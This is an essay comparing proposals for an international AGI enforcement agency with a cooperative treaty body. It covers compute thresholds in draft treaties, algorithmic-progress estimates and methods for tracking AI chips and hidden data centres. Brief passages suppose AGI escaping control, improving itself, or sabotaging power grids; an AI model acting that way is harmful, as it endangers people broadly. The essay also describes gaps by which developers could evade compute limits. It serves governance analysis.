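# An International "World Police" for AGI Compared with a Cooperative Governance Organization

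## The two proposed bodies and where the ideas come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. For about ten years, researchers have proposed international bodies to keep its development from ending in catastrophe, and the proposals lean one of two ways. Some would create a sort of "World Police", an international agency with the power to find and stop unauthorized AGI projects, even in countries that never agreed to its rules. Others would create a cooperative organization that states join by treaty to set common rules, build AGI together or share what it produces, and that acts mainly through its members' consent.

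AGI has no agreed definition. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a single worldwide AI facility, lists uses of the term ranging from systems better than people "at most economically valuable work" to superintelligence. It helps to distinguish AGI from superintelligence, which means a system far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual task. One conjecture is that an AGI able to do AI research might become superintelligent by repeatedly improving its own design. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Beyond MAD?*, report that AI researchers were mostly unsure whether AGI would arrive, or lead to superintelligence if it did.

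Developers train an AI model by running it over enormous quantities of data and adjusting its internal numbers until its output is good enough. This takes compute, meaning processing power, most of which comes from specialized chips. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of individual arithmetic operations. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, attributes the power of today's AI to the quantity of this computation. The finished model is a set of files. Training it may be very expensive, but anyone who obtains the files can copy them for almost nothing, and Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy expect AGI to be much easier to reproduce than earlier disruptive technologies.

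### The problem both bodies address

If a laboratory in one country trains an AGI that it cannot control, or one that it controls and turns against its rivals, the harm could spread to other countries. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an opinion article from September 2026, Miotti argues that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten every nation.

Competition makes a careless project more likely. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes a race in which developers who fear coming second spend less on safety research, refuse to delay for testing, and drop control methods that use up compute or reduce performance. A government could forbid these practices within its borders, but a developer can get around a local ban by moving, as Aguirre points out. No state has the authority to inspect and overrule all the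 others, so a government that restrains its own laboratories may let another country's laboratories take the lead.

The title of Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's paper refers to MAD, or mutually assured destruction. Nuclear powers have relied on this doctrine, under which neither side attacks because both would perish. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy doubt that such deterrence would be enough for AGI. A belligerent state's AGI might work out how to wreck a rival's economy, or spread code that takes over power grids and communication networks. This argument is brief and relies on guesses about what AGI could do. But they also worry about private companies that cut corners and about small groups of hackers, and a threat of retaliation does little to prevent an unintended disaster.

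Both proposals depend on the disputed premise that dangerous AGI is likely enough to justify extraordinary institutions. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn assume that superintelligence will arrive this century and say explicitly that they do not argue for this. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy cite a 2017 survey in which 48 percent of the expert respondents agreed that society should prioritize work on reducing AI's potential risks. This result shows considerable concern about those risks, but it does not show support for a world agency.

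### The two designs of 2018

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy present both designs in an eight-page article for a journal of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. They treat the designs as complementary because they want layers of protection, so that if one layer fails, another still holds.

The proposed cooperative body would be a special United Nations agency dedicated solely to developing AGI safely. Countries would supply resources and invest equitably, and the agency would build the world's first and only AGI, with safety requirements at every level. As a first step, every UN member would ratify a "Benevolent AGI Treaty". The treaty would make the system a global public good, with everyone sharing equally in its benefits and remaining risks, and no party able to monopolize it or turn it against the others. The suggested foundation is the 23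 principles from a 2017 conference on AI at Asilomar.

The cooperative organization is modelled on the International Space Station, which former rivals in the space race built and run together. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy admit that an AGI programme would need better coordination than the station does. A more important difference for comparing the two bodies is that the states that built the station kept their own space programmes. Nobody objected, because a second station endangers no one. The joint AGI would have to be the only one, so somebody would have to stop other AGI projects, and the station is no precedent for that.

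Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy also cite a game-theoretic model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which cooperation between teams is safer than a race. In the same model, however, the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's work. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy reply that this applies only if nations seek strategic dominance or advantage, but earlier in the article they expect several states to seek such an advantage through AGI.

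The proposed enforcement body is a "global watchdog agency" with jurisdiction over every nation. It would track the AGI programmes of states, companies and rogue developers, although the paper considers rogue developers harder, but not impossible, to track. The agency could intercept unlawful attempts to develop AGI and decide on its own to freeze or terminate a programme. The paper calls it a singleton, a term for one governing authority over the whole world, but limits its authority to AGI development. It would use the cybersecurity infrastructure and intelligence services of participating states without serving their national interests. The paper recommends learning from the history of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and considers states less likely to create the watchdog than the joint project.

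The watchdog's charter would be the same Benevolent AGI Treaty. If every UN member ratifies it, the watchdog's worldwide jurisdiction rests on consent, and the watchdog resembles a strict branch of a cooperative organization. If one country refuses, the watchdog must either stay out of that country and fail to do its job, or act there without permission. Its jurisdiction over all nations and its power of unilateral termination suggest that it would act without permission. But Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy do not describe what would happen if a country that had not ratified the treaty turned the agency's staff away, or what force, if any, the agency would command.

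Earlier, they are also persuaded by an argument from Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, that outright bans may backfire because a ban draws attention to the forbidden work and tempts people to break it. They expect a research culture that stigmatizes unsafe designs to have more effect over time. A watchdog that closes down laboratories seems open to Baum's objection, and they do not explain how it would avoid the problem. Their other layers include an industry consortium, a body to write safety standards for companies, and Ben Goertzel's "Nanny AI", an AI system that would monitor AGI projects worldwide and delay them. They concede that the Nanny AI has risks of its own.

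The 2018 proposal's pairing of a central project with a monitoring force comes from a 2016 working paper by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, an earlier version of the chapter on public policy. In a note to the published chapter, Bostrom and colleagues name two ways to stabilize the world against a dangerous technology: centralize control of it, or set up a monitoring regime that can detect and intercept any move to deploy it for destruction. The 2018 watchdog would act earlier, against development, before anyone had a system to deploy, so it would have to judge projects by what they might become.

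### The air police of 1944

People wanted to hand dangerous technologies to an international force before computers existed. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, draws on Waqar Zaidi's history of aviation and atomic energy between 1920 and 1950. British and American internationalists hoped that civil aviation would bind the world together through trade and communication while an international air force kept the peace. In practice, many of the plans relied on national air forces, notably the proposer's own, under an international flag. In 1933, *The Economist* was wary of French ambitions but still found the case for internationalization "overwhelming" because flying by its nature crosses borders, and people now make much the same argument about AI.

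In 1944 the American Society of International Law discussed such a force in detail. Quincy Wright, a scholar of international law, saw it as "an effective spearpoint for police action" that an international council could use at once wherever aggression occurred or threatened. Enthusiasm had waned a few months later at the Dumbarton Oaks conference, where the Allied powers outlined the United Nations. The Soviet delegation raised the possibility of an international force, but the negotiators settled for national contingents that states would make available to the Security Council under special agreements. Article 43 of the UN Charter committed states to this, with the numbers and types of forces to be settled "as soon as possible". Chesterman notes that no state has yet concluded such an agreement. The committee of military staff that was to advise the Council on using these forces reported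 in 1948 that it could not complete its mandate. It still meets, but formally has nothing on its agenda.

States accepted an international police power in principle but did not give it the means to act. Proposals for international control of atomic energy, including the American Baruch Plan of 1946, also failed. How much this history counts against an AGI watchdog depends on whom it would have to stop. The air police were meant to stop aggression by governments. An unauthorized AGI project might belong to a government, but it might equally belong to a company or small group in a country whose government wants it stopped. In that case, the national police could stop it.

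### Policing and governance in a vulnerable world

The other antecedent, Bostrom's 2019 article *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, addresses this difference between a danger that governments want to suppress and a danger that governments pose. Bostrom asks what would happen if some future invention made the devastation of civilization very likely by default. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether such an invention exists, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it does not.

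He argues that present institutions would cope badly because of two gaps. Governments cannot reliably stop every individual or small group on their territory from doing something highly illegal, and no mechanism reliably makes governments cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. He proposes "preventive policing" to close the gap within states, meaning the capacity to catch a destructive act in preparation with extremely high reliability. He proposes "global governance" to close the gap between states, meaning the capacity to secure cooperation even when a state has strong reasons to break an agreement or never sign it.

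Bostrom's examples show why he keeps the two apart. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, almost every government would want to prevent it, and would have to watch people closely enough to do so. In his most intrusive version, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, which would cost under 1 percent of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. If instead whichever nuclear power struck first would survive mostly unharmed, even perfect surveillance of citizens would not help, because the governments themselves would have the motive to attack. Some dangers, Bostrom adds, "would require both". If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every state would have to monitor its population, and any state that refused, even out of respect for privacy, would endanger all the others.

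Bostrom's article lists AI as one of several possible examples, along with biological weapons and swarms of killer drones. He does not propose an AGI agency and gives no overall verdict on stronger surveillance or governance. He warns that despots could use the surveillance against rebellion, and that rule by a world government in the wrong hands might be irreversible.

His distinction nonetheless clears up a confusion in the phrase "World Police". An international body that overrules governments would provide what Bostrom calls global governance, while each state would still do most of the policing, in his sense of the word. How much policing AGI requires depends on the size of a dangerous project. If only a vast data centre can train an AGI, inspectors need to watch a limited number of buildings, but the "homebrewed" AI that Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy fear would shift the search towards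 private citizens.

A cooperative organization also provides governance in Bostrom's sense, but it meets his standard only if every state able to build AGI joins and stays, because the capacity he has in mind must work even on states that refuse to sign. Bostrom also describes another kind of danger, in which the leading actors coordinate well but agree to go ahead with a technology because they wrongly expect its benefits to outweigh its costs. A joint AGI project could fail this way with its members' full consent, and an enforcement body that had stopped all rival projects would not have prevented it.

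### The label and the range of designs

"World Police" appears to be an informal label with no known author in the literature on AGI. It describes a family of designs, and similar phrases are used in journalism. allAfrica's *The World Needs a 'Global Ai Cop' Before It Is Too Late*, a September 2026 opinion piece, calls for a "global cop" but says this should not be an organization that controls AI. The word "police" suggests officers and a standing force, neither of which Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy mention.

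Designs that put prohibition first differ considerably in how they would enforce it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full example treaty that would hold back superintelligence until people can develop it safely, a plan for reaching the treaty in stages, and methods for locating and monitoring existing AI chips. Aguirre would have states enforce agreed rules themselves, without a global force. Cooperative joint projects have remained popular since 2018. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours one, and *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* combines a single shared facility with a moratorium on advanced AI development everywhere else. MAGIC belongs to both families because its monopoly would have to be enforced, so the table contrasts the two designs in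 their pure forms.

| | Enforcement body ("World Police") | Cooperative organization |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Can act against a project without the consent of the state where it is located | Acts mainly through the consent that members give by treaty |
| Mandate | Find and stop unauthorized AGI development | Set common rules, build AGI jointly or share its benefits |
| Main tool | Power to intercept, freeze or terminate a project | Pooled resources and a share in the results |
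| Non-members | Claims jurisdiction over them | Has no direct authority over them and must persuade them to join |

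## What would count as unauthorized development

An enforcement body needs a rule that lets an inspector identify an illegal project before it has produced anything. Once somebody has built a dangerous system, copies may already have spread, and Aguirre expects a developer who has paid for the system to be under great pressure to use it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds that once a model exists that can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments have to control the running of models as well as their training, which is more invasive.

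The published drafts usually combine limits on capabilities, compute and research. A capability limit forbids systems that can do certain things. A compute limit forbids training runs above a certain size. A research limit forbids work on methods that would make powerful systems easier to build.

Capability limits come closest to addressing what people fear. The 2025 agreement describes them as preferable but rejects them because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI system will be able to do until someone has trained it. Compute is easier to check in advance. A developer has to assemble the chips and can estimate the number of operations before starting, and an inspector can compare that estimate with a fixed limit. Arms control has used numerical limits before, as in 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons underground.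 Such limits leave less room for argument than a description does. But Aguirre calls compute a blunt tool, because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

### The MIRI agreement

The 2025 agreement is the most detailed attempt to write such a rule. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta wrote it and published it that November. All four are on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research organization. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction.

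Under the MIRI agreement, states promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, to prevent anyone in their jurisdiction from doing so, and not to permit activities that "materially advance" towards it. The drafters also want to stop short of any AGI that could automate AI research. They turn these promises into limits on training:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), the agreement prohibits a training run.
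- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a state must report the run before it starts and supply the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. The run needs approval and may use only techniques on an official whitelist.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.

The limit is lower for post-training, at 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned general patterns from a very large dataset. The agreement also counts any further training of a model that existed before it took effect as post-training. The drafters estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had openly released the files for many of them, so nobody could recall them. The agreement would let people keep using these models but not change them very much.

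The ban is strict by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The drafters set the limit below that to leave a margin for better algorithms, though they describe all their numbers as guesses. They allow exceptions for activities such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, in some cases even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

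A second limit requires any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips to be in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* uses the same figure and notes that it is twice the number that the book calls clearly safe.

### Two other sets of numbers

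The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is older than the MIRI agreement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) uses it as a "Moratorium Threshold". The paper also sets a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP, above which developers must show that they are following safety rules. Its ban would apply to possessing and using systems above the ceiling as well as developing them. It would have outlawed the models that the MIRI agreement lets people keep if it had been adopted unchanged in 2025.

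The two drafts also count operations differently. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers can also train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which take less work to process. Read literally, his definition would leave those operations out. The MIRI agreement includes them by counting the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

Aguirre sets his training cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher. No system had used that much when he wrote in March 2025. His cap also has a different aim, which is to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He leaves AGI mostly to liability law and licensing. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. The developer of such a system would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if the developer was not at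 fault. Systems that clearly lacked one of the three properties would face milder rules. Aguirre concedes that a compute cap, unless quite low, is unlikely to prevent a dangerous AGI.

| | Miotti | Aguirre | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibits training above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training |
| Oversight or reporting begins at | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in operation | 10²² FLOP |
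| Fixed limit on speed of operation | None | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | None |
| Treatment of AGI and superintelligence as such | Bans both by definition | Strict liability and licensing for AGI | Bans superintelligence, and presumes that unlicensed runs above the limits aim at it |

### From FLOP to chips and days

A limit in FLOP means little until one knows how long a given set of chips would take to reach it. The formula is:

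time = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilization, sixteen H100s perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. They need about 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP and about five years to perform 10²⁴.

The MIRI agreement is more cautious and assumes that the developer uses 8-bit numbers, which doubles the peak speed, and achieves 50 percent utilization. Under these assumptions, sixteen chips reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. The agreement describes two years as long enough to make a forbidden run on undeclared chips "somewhat impractical".

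The paper does not calculate how long sixteen chips would take to reach 10²³ FLOP, the limit on post-training, but on the same assumptions it is 73 days. Someone with sixteen undeclared chips, which are legal to own, could therefore exceed the limit in that time by post-training an openly released model. The agreement forbids this, but the chip rule does not prevent it, so the enforcement body would have to detect it in some other way.

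### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute by improving algorithms and training data. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of *r* every year. A training run *t* years after the agreement is signed will then match a run that used *r*ᵗ times as much compute at signing. If *r* is 3, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years after signing will match a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at signing. If *r* is 6, it will match a run of about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

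The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covers the years 2012 to 2023, and the MIRI agreement relies on it. The figure of 6 is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

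*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. The value of *k*, 0.168, is an average from comparisons of different-sized models that Meta trained by the same recipe. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 6 a year.

This estimate is fragile because only three families of models had enough data, and the most recent, LLaMA 3.1, gives a factor of 20, against 4 and 5 for the others. Across the three, Ho and colleagues report a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. When they look only at the models with the best algorithms at each date, the central estimate rises to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

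Other estimates differ just as widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of roughly 3 to 4. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys published figures whose error bars run from 1.1 to 300, and gives a best guess of 10, probably between 2 and 50. Three of the *Rosetta Stone* paper's five authors work at Epoch AI, a research institute, so the two sources are hardly independent. At a factor of 10 a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after three years match what a run at Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ could achieve at the start.

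The highest estimate comes from MIRI's own *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses models released from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the smallest training run needed to reach each level of capability shrank. Unlike the 2024 study, it includes post-training. The weighted average is a factor of 60 a year, and the median is 16. The post forecasts a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. This rate is relevant to an enforcement body because it measures how soon a small project can repeat what a large one has already done. The post appeared about a month after the agreement, and if it is even roughly right, the margin that the drafters left below the frontier would last much less time than their factor of 3 implies.

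A cap might itself slow the decline, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If much of the measured progress depended on larger runs in this way, progress would be slower under a cap. However, the experiments were tiny compared with real training runs. Better data, which may account for most of the progress, would also continue to improve small models.

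### Why the drafters restrict research

Lowering the limit every year would solve this problem only for a while. Miotti's treaty provides for an annual review to address it, and Aguirre would make his caps adjustable, although he admits that a cap might not stay useful for very long. To hold capability steady at a factor of 6 a year, the body would have to cut the limit from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4.6 × 10²¹ within three years. On the MIRI drafters' assumptions, sixteen undeclared chips could complete a run of that size in less than three and a half days. The limit on chips would also have to fall, and even at a factor of 3 a year it would be below a single H100 after three years. Eventually the body would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. The drafters doubt that anyone could do this, and think it would be wrong to try.

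The MIRI agreement therefore aims to stop this progress by restricting research into training methods that would bring general-purpose systems closer to superintelligence or greatly reduce the compute they need. It also restricts work on spreading training runs across many small sites, improving AI chip manufacturing, and designing more efficient chips. A division of the agreement's technical body would classify each kind of restricted research as either controlled (allowed under monitoring) or prohibited. States may not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, or help anyone else do it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted.

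The drafters worry about sudden drops in the compute needed as well as steady improvement. They cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2 in one step, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that would give the body very little warning. Another approach to AI might need far less compute from the outset, in which case limits on large training runs would not cover it.

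The drafters call restrictions on research controversial and "normally a bad idea", and their precedents are mixed. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. It remains unsettled whether this is compatible with free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*, which had planned to reveal how the hydrogen bomb works. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some of the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, a new technique that worried them. In AI, by contrast, the relevant knowledge has already spread through private companies, as the drafters acknowledge, and many of the people who have it do not share MIRI's fears.

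### Banning something that nobody can define

An obvious objection to all these drafts is that superintelligence is too unclear a target for a ban. The MIRI agreement defines it as an AI system so far beyond people in its thinking that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test. AGI is no easier to identify. Miotti's treaty bans any system with human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and people could argue for years about whether existing systems already qualify.

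MIRI's draft agreement presumes that any unauthorized development above its training limits is aimed at creating superintelligence, so an inspector only has to count operations. Nobody has to prove what the developer intended or what the finished model could have done. The technical body can revise the limits if they turn out to be wrong.

For training runs this seems to me to be a good answer, but it has a price.

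A harmless run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal unless the developer obtains an exception, while a dangerous model trained with less compute may be allowed. The definition is much weaker for research. The agreement restricts work that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence, and it has no numerical threshold to replace that vague term. A chemist who finds a more efficient way to train a drug-discovery model may have found a more efficient way to train any other model, so officials would have to decide case by case.

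The drafters admit that even their definition of "AI" may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers. They kept it broad because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to look for methods the wording didn't cover.

### Gains made after training

The MIRI agreement counts any computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers, so it covers post-training. It does not count techniques that leave those numbers unchanged, such as prompting (wording a model's instructions so that it performs better). It also does not cap the compute that a finished model uses to answer a question. A model could therefore pass inspection and then improve considerably without another training run. Since OpenAI's o-series, developers have obtained better answers by letting models work on a problem for longer, which the drafters mention as an early sign that training compute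 may become a less reliable guide to a model's abilities.

Aguirre's limit on speed of operation addresses part of this problem, but the limit is generous. It allows 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s.

Developers can also use large models to train small ones through distillation, in which the small model learns to imitate the larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the language model BERT and took about 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT. The MIRI agreement leaves many large models in use, and the operations they use to produce examples for a smaller model seem to fall outside the agreement's definition of a training run. The whitelist could exclude distillation, but it applies only above 10²² FLOP.

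The hardest case is a model that does AI research itself. In August 2025 the drafters judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. That judgement is now more than a year old, and the drafters warned that monitoring would become harder the longer governments waited. If a model can do restricted research, the body has to know what people use it for as well as how much compute went into training it. The drafters say it is unclear how difficult that would be.

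## How unauthorized development would be detected

Inspectors can only count operations on chips they know about. In *How to Catch a GPU* (GPUs are the most common kind of AI chip), Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) therefore divide detection into three tasks: tracking newly made chips, finding existing undeclared chips, and making sure nobody misuses the chips already being monitored. They compared eight sets of proposals and found that most of the attention goes to monitored chips, but they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

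| Step | Information that goes in | What inspectors learn | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering chips | Factory output, sales records, owners' declarations | How many chips exist and where they ought to be | Good records for most chips, but no international register |
| Finding undeclared sites | Satellite images, electricity data, sales records | Which buildings might hold undeclared chips | Works for large sites, poor below about 10,000 chips |
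| Inspecting declared sites | Serial numbers, inventories, visits | Whether the registered chips are present and working | Ready, but labour-intensive |
| Checking workloads | Power readings, data traffic, records of training | Whether the chips did what their owner declared | Mostly at the research stage |
| Asking people | Interviews, whistleblowers' reports, intelligence | Violations that instruments may miss | Ready, but of uncertain effectiveness |

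### From the factory to the data centre

The MIRI agreement starts with a register of chips. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would list every group of chips above the limit of 16 H100s. The list would give each group's location, the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and the equipment that connects them. The state would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. Even a broken chip would stay on the list until the agreement's technical body had certified its destruction.

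A register based on owners' declarations leaves out whatever the owners choose not to declare. Factory records provide an independent count, and AI chips come from very few factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Under the agreement, monitors would follow each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

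Koopmanschap and Barten think that this would work today, because governments could halt production if tracking failed. Their technical analysis leaves out legal, commercial and diplomatic obstacles, such as Taiwan's disputed status. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the MIRI drafters point out that it already lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips. They also acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain.

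Chips that have already left the factory are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures that put the world's total at about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Public information links 15.7 million of them to a company, another 1.1 million are somewhere in China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace many of these and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A million chips would fill a hundred sites of 10,000 each, though nothing suggests anyone has collected them like this. The MIRI drafters estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

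The United States already has to track chips after a sale, because it restricts their export to China and other countries. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate ten ways of doing this that the US Bureau of Industry and Security could introduce within about a year. They rate checks of shipping documents and of a buyer's line of business the weakest, since people can forge documents. They rate random return requests much higher. The Bureau would pick a chip's serial number at random, and the owner would have one or two days to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The burden would be small, because data centres replace faulty chips anyway. One study of 1,056 chips found that operators replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. Nobody has yet used this method to enforce export controls.

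Another new method measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so if *c* is the speed of light and *t* the time for the round trip, the distance *d* between the chip and the server obeys:

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. This may show that the chip has not been moved to another continent, but not which building it is in. Researchers have built a rough prototype for the H100, and Nvidia is developing a version for its newer Blackwell chips. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. The method works only if the owner connects the chip, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that a determined owner could distort the result.

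These tools rely on an exporting country's legal power over its sellers. An international body would have to get that power from each government, including governments it suspected.

### Finding sites that nobody has declared

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws roughly 10 megawatts (MW), nearly all of which turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a data centre of this size usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which is conspicuous because the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of very large commercial buildings have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of other commercial buildings. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and the equipment for 100 chips has no distinctive appearance.

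Joshua Clymer's data centre classifier, which searches satellite images, identified every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their threshold of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the test did not include sites that somebody had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

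Electricity records may help inspectors find unauthorized data centres, but many other facilities also use a lot of power. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady amounts of power. Inspectors can use the records to decide where to look, but they then have to visit the sites. Under the MIRI agreement, inspectors would visit smelters and desalination plants to check that these are not data centres.

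Satellites are therefore of little use for enforcing a limit of 16 chips. The MIRI drafters rely on domestic authorities instead, which can make reporting compulsory, demand sales records and question the technicians who build data centres. Their schedule begins with the largest sites:

- On the first day, the authorities would start monitoring every group of more than 10,000 H100s or the equivalent.
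- By day 10, they would have located every group of more than 1,000.
- By day 100, they would have located every group of more than 100.
- The remaining groups above 16 would take up to two years.

The schedule is short, and the drafters hope governments will start searching before the agreement takes effect. Each country's police would do most of the searching for small sites. If a government were running a secret project itself, foreign inspectors would have to discover that its police had left something out.

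### How much warning inspectors would have

A site's power use also indicates how fast it could break the rules. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's Colossus data centre needed about 300 MW for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kW per chip. At that rate, 10,000 similar chips would need about 15 MW. A satellite would have a good chance of spotting a site using that much power if nobody had disguised it.

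Suppose that each of these chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is what an H100 manages at 40 percent of its peak speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸. The time they need for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days

If inspectors notice the 10,000-chip site only when its power use jumps, they have 29 days to confirm their suspicion and get someone to act. With 100,000 chips, they would have three days. The compute limit matters just as much. 10,000 chips would take about eight years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but less than three days to reach the MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP.

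The MIRI agreement's procedure is slower than that. A state has five days to respond to another state's concern. If the explanation is unsatisfactory and the agreement's governing council orders an inspection, the state has another 24 hours to let the inspectors in. By then the run could have finished twice. The agreement sets short deadlines for this reason and allows faster action in emergencies, but with a ceiling this low, warning has to come earlier to be useful, while someone is still buying the chips and constructing the building.

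### Smaller and scattered training runs

Better algorithms would shorten the warning further and make the site harder to see. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today will need 1,000 in just over two years. At a factor of 10 a year, the same drop will take one year. Satellites work fairly well for detecting a 10,000-chip site but would mostly miss one with 1,000 chips. More efficient chips have a similar effect, because they do the same work with less electricity and cooling.

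Developers are also learning to divide training among several places. A register of large buildings is less useful if no single building does enough of the training to attract attention. The MIRI agreement is meant to cover this by treating chips as one group if they share a site, have a fast connection between them or work together over a network. Inspectors would still have to discover that distant chips are working together, and for that they would depend more on network data, purchase records and people than on photographs.

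The technical literature is less useful here. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude ordinary consumer chips and say further research is needed on whether these could be used to break an agreement.

### Visiting the declared sites

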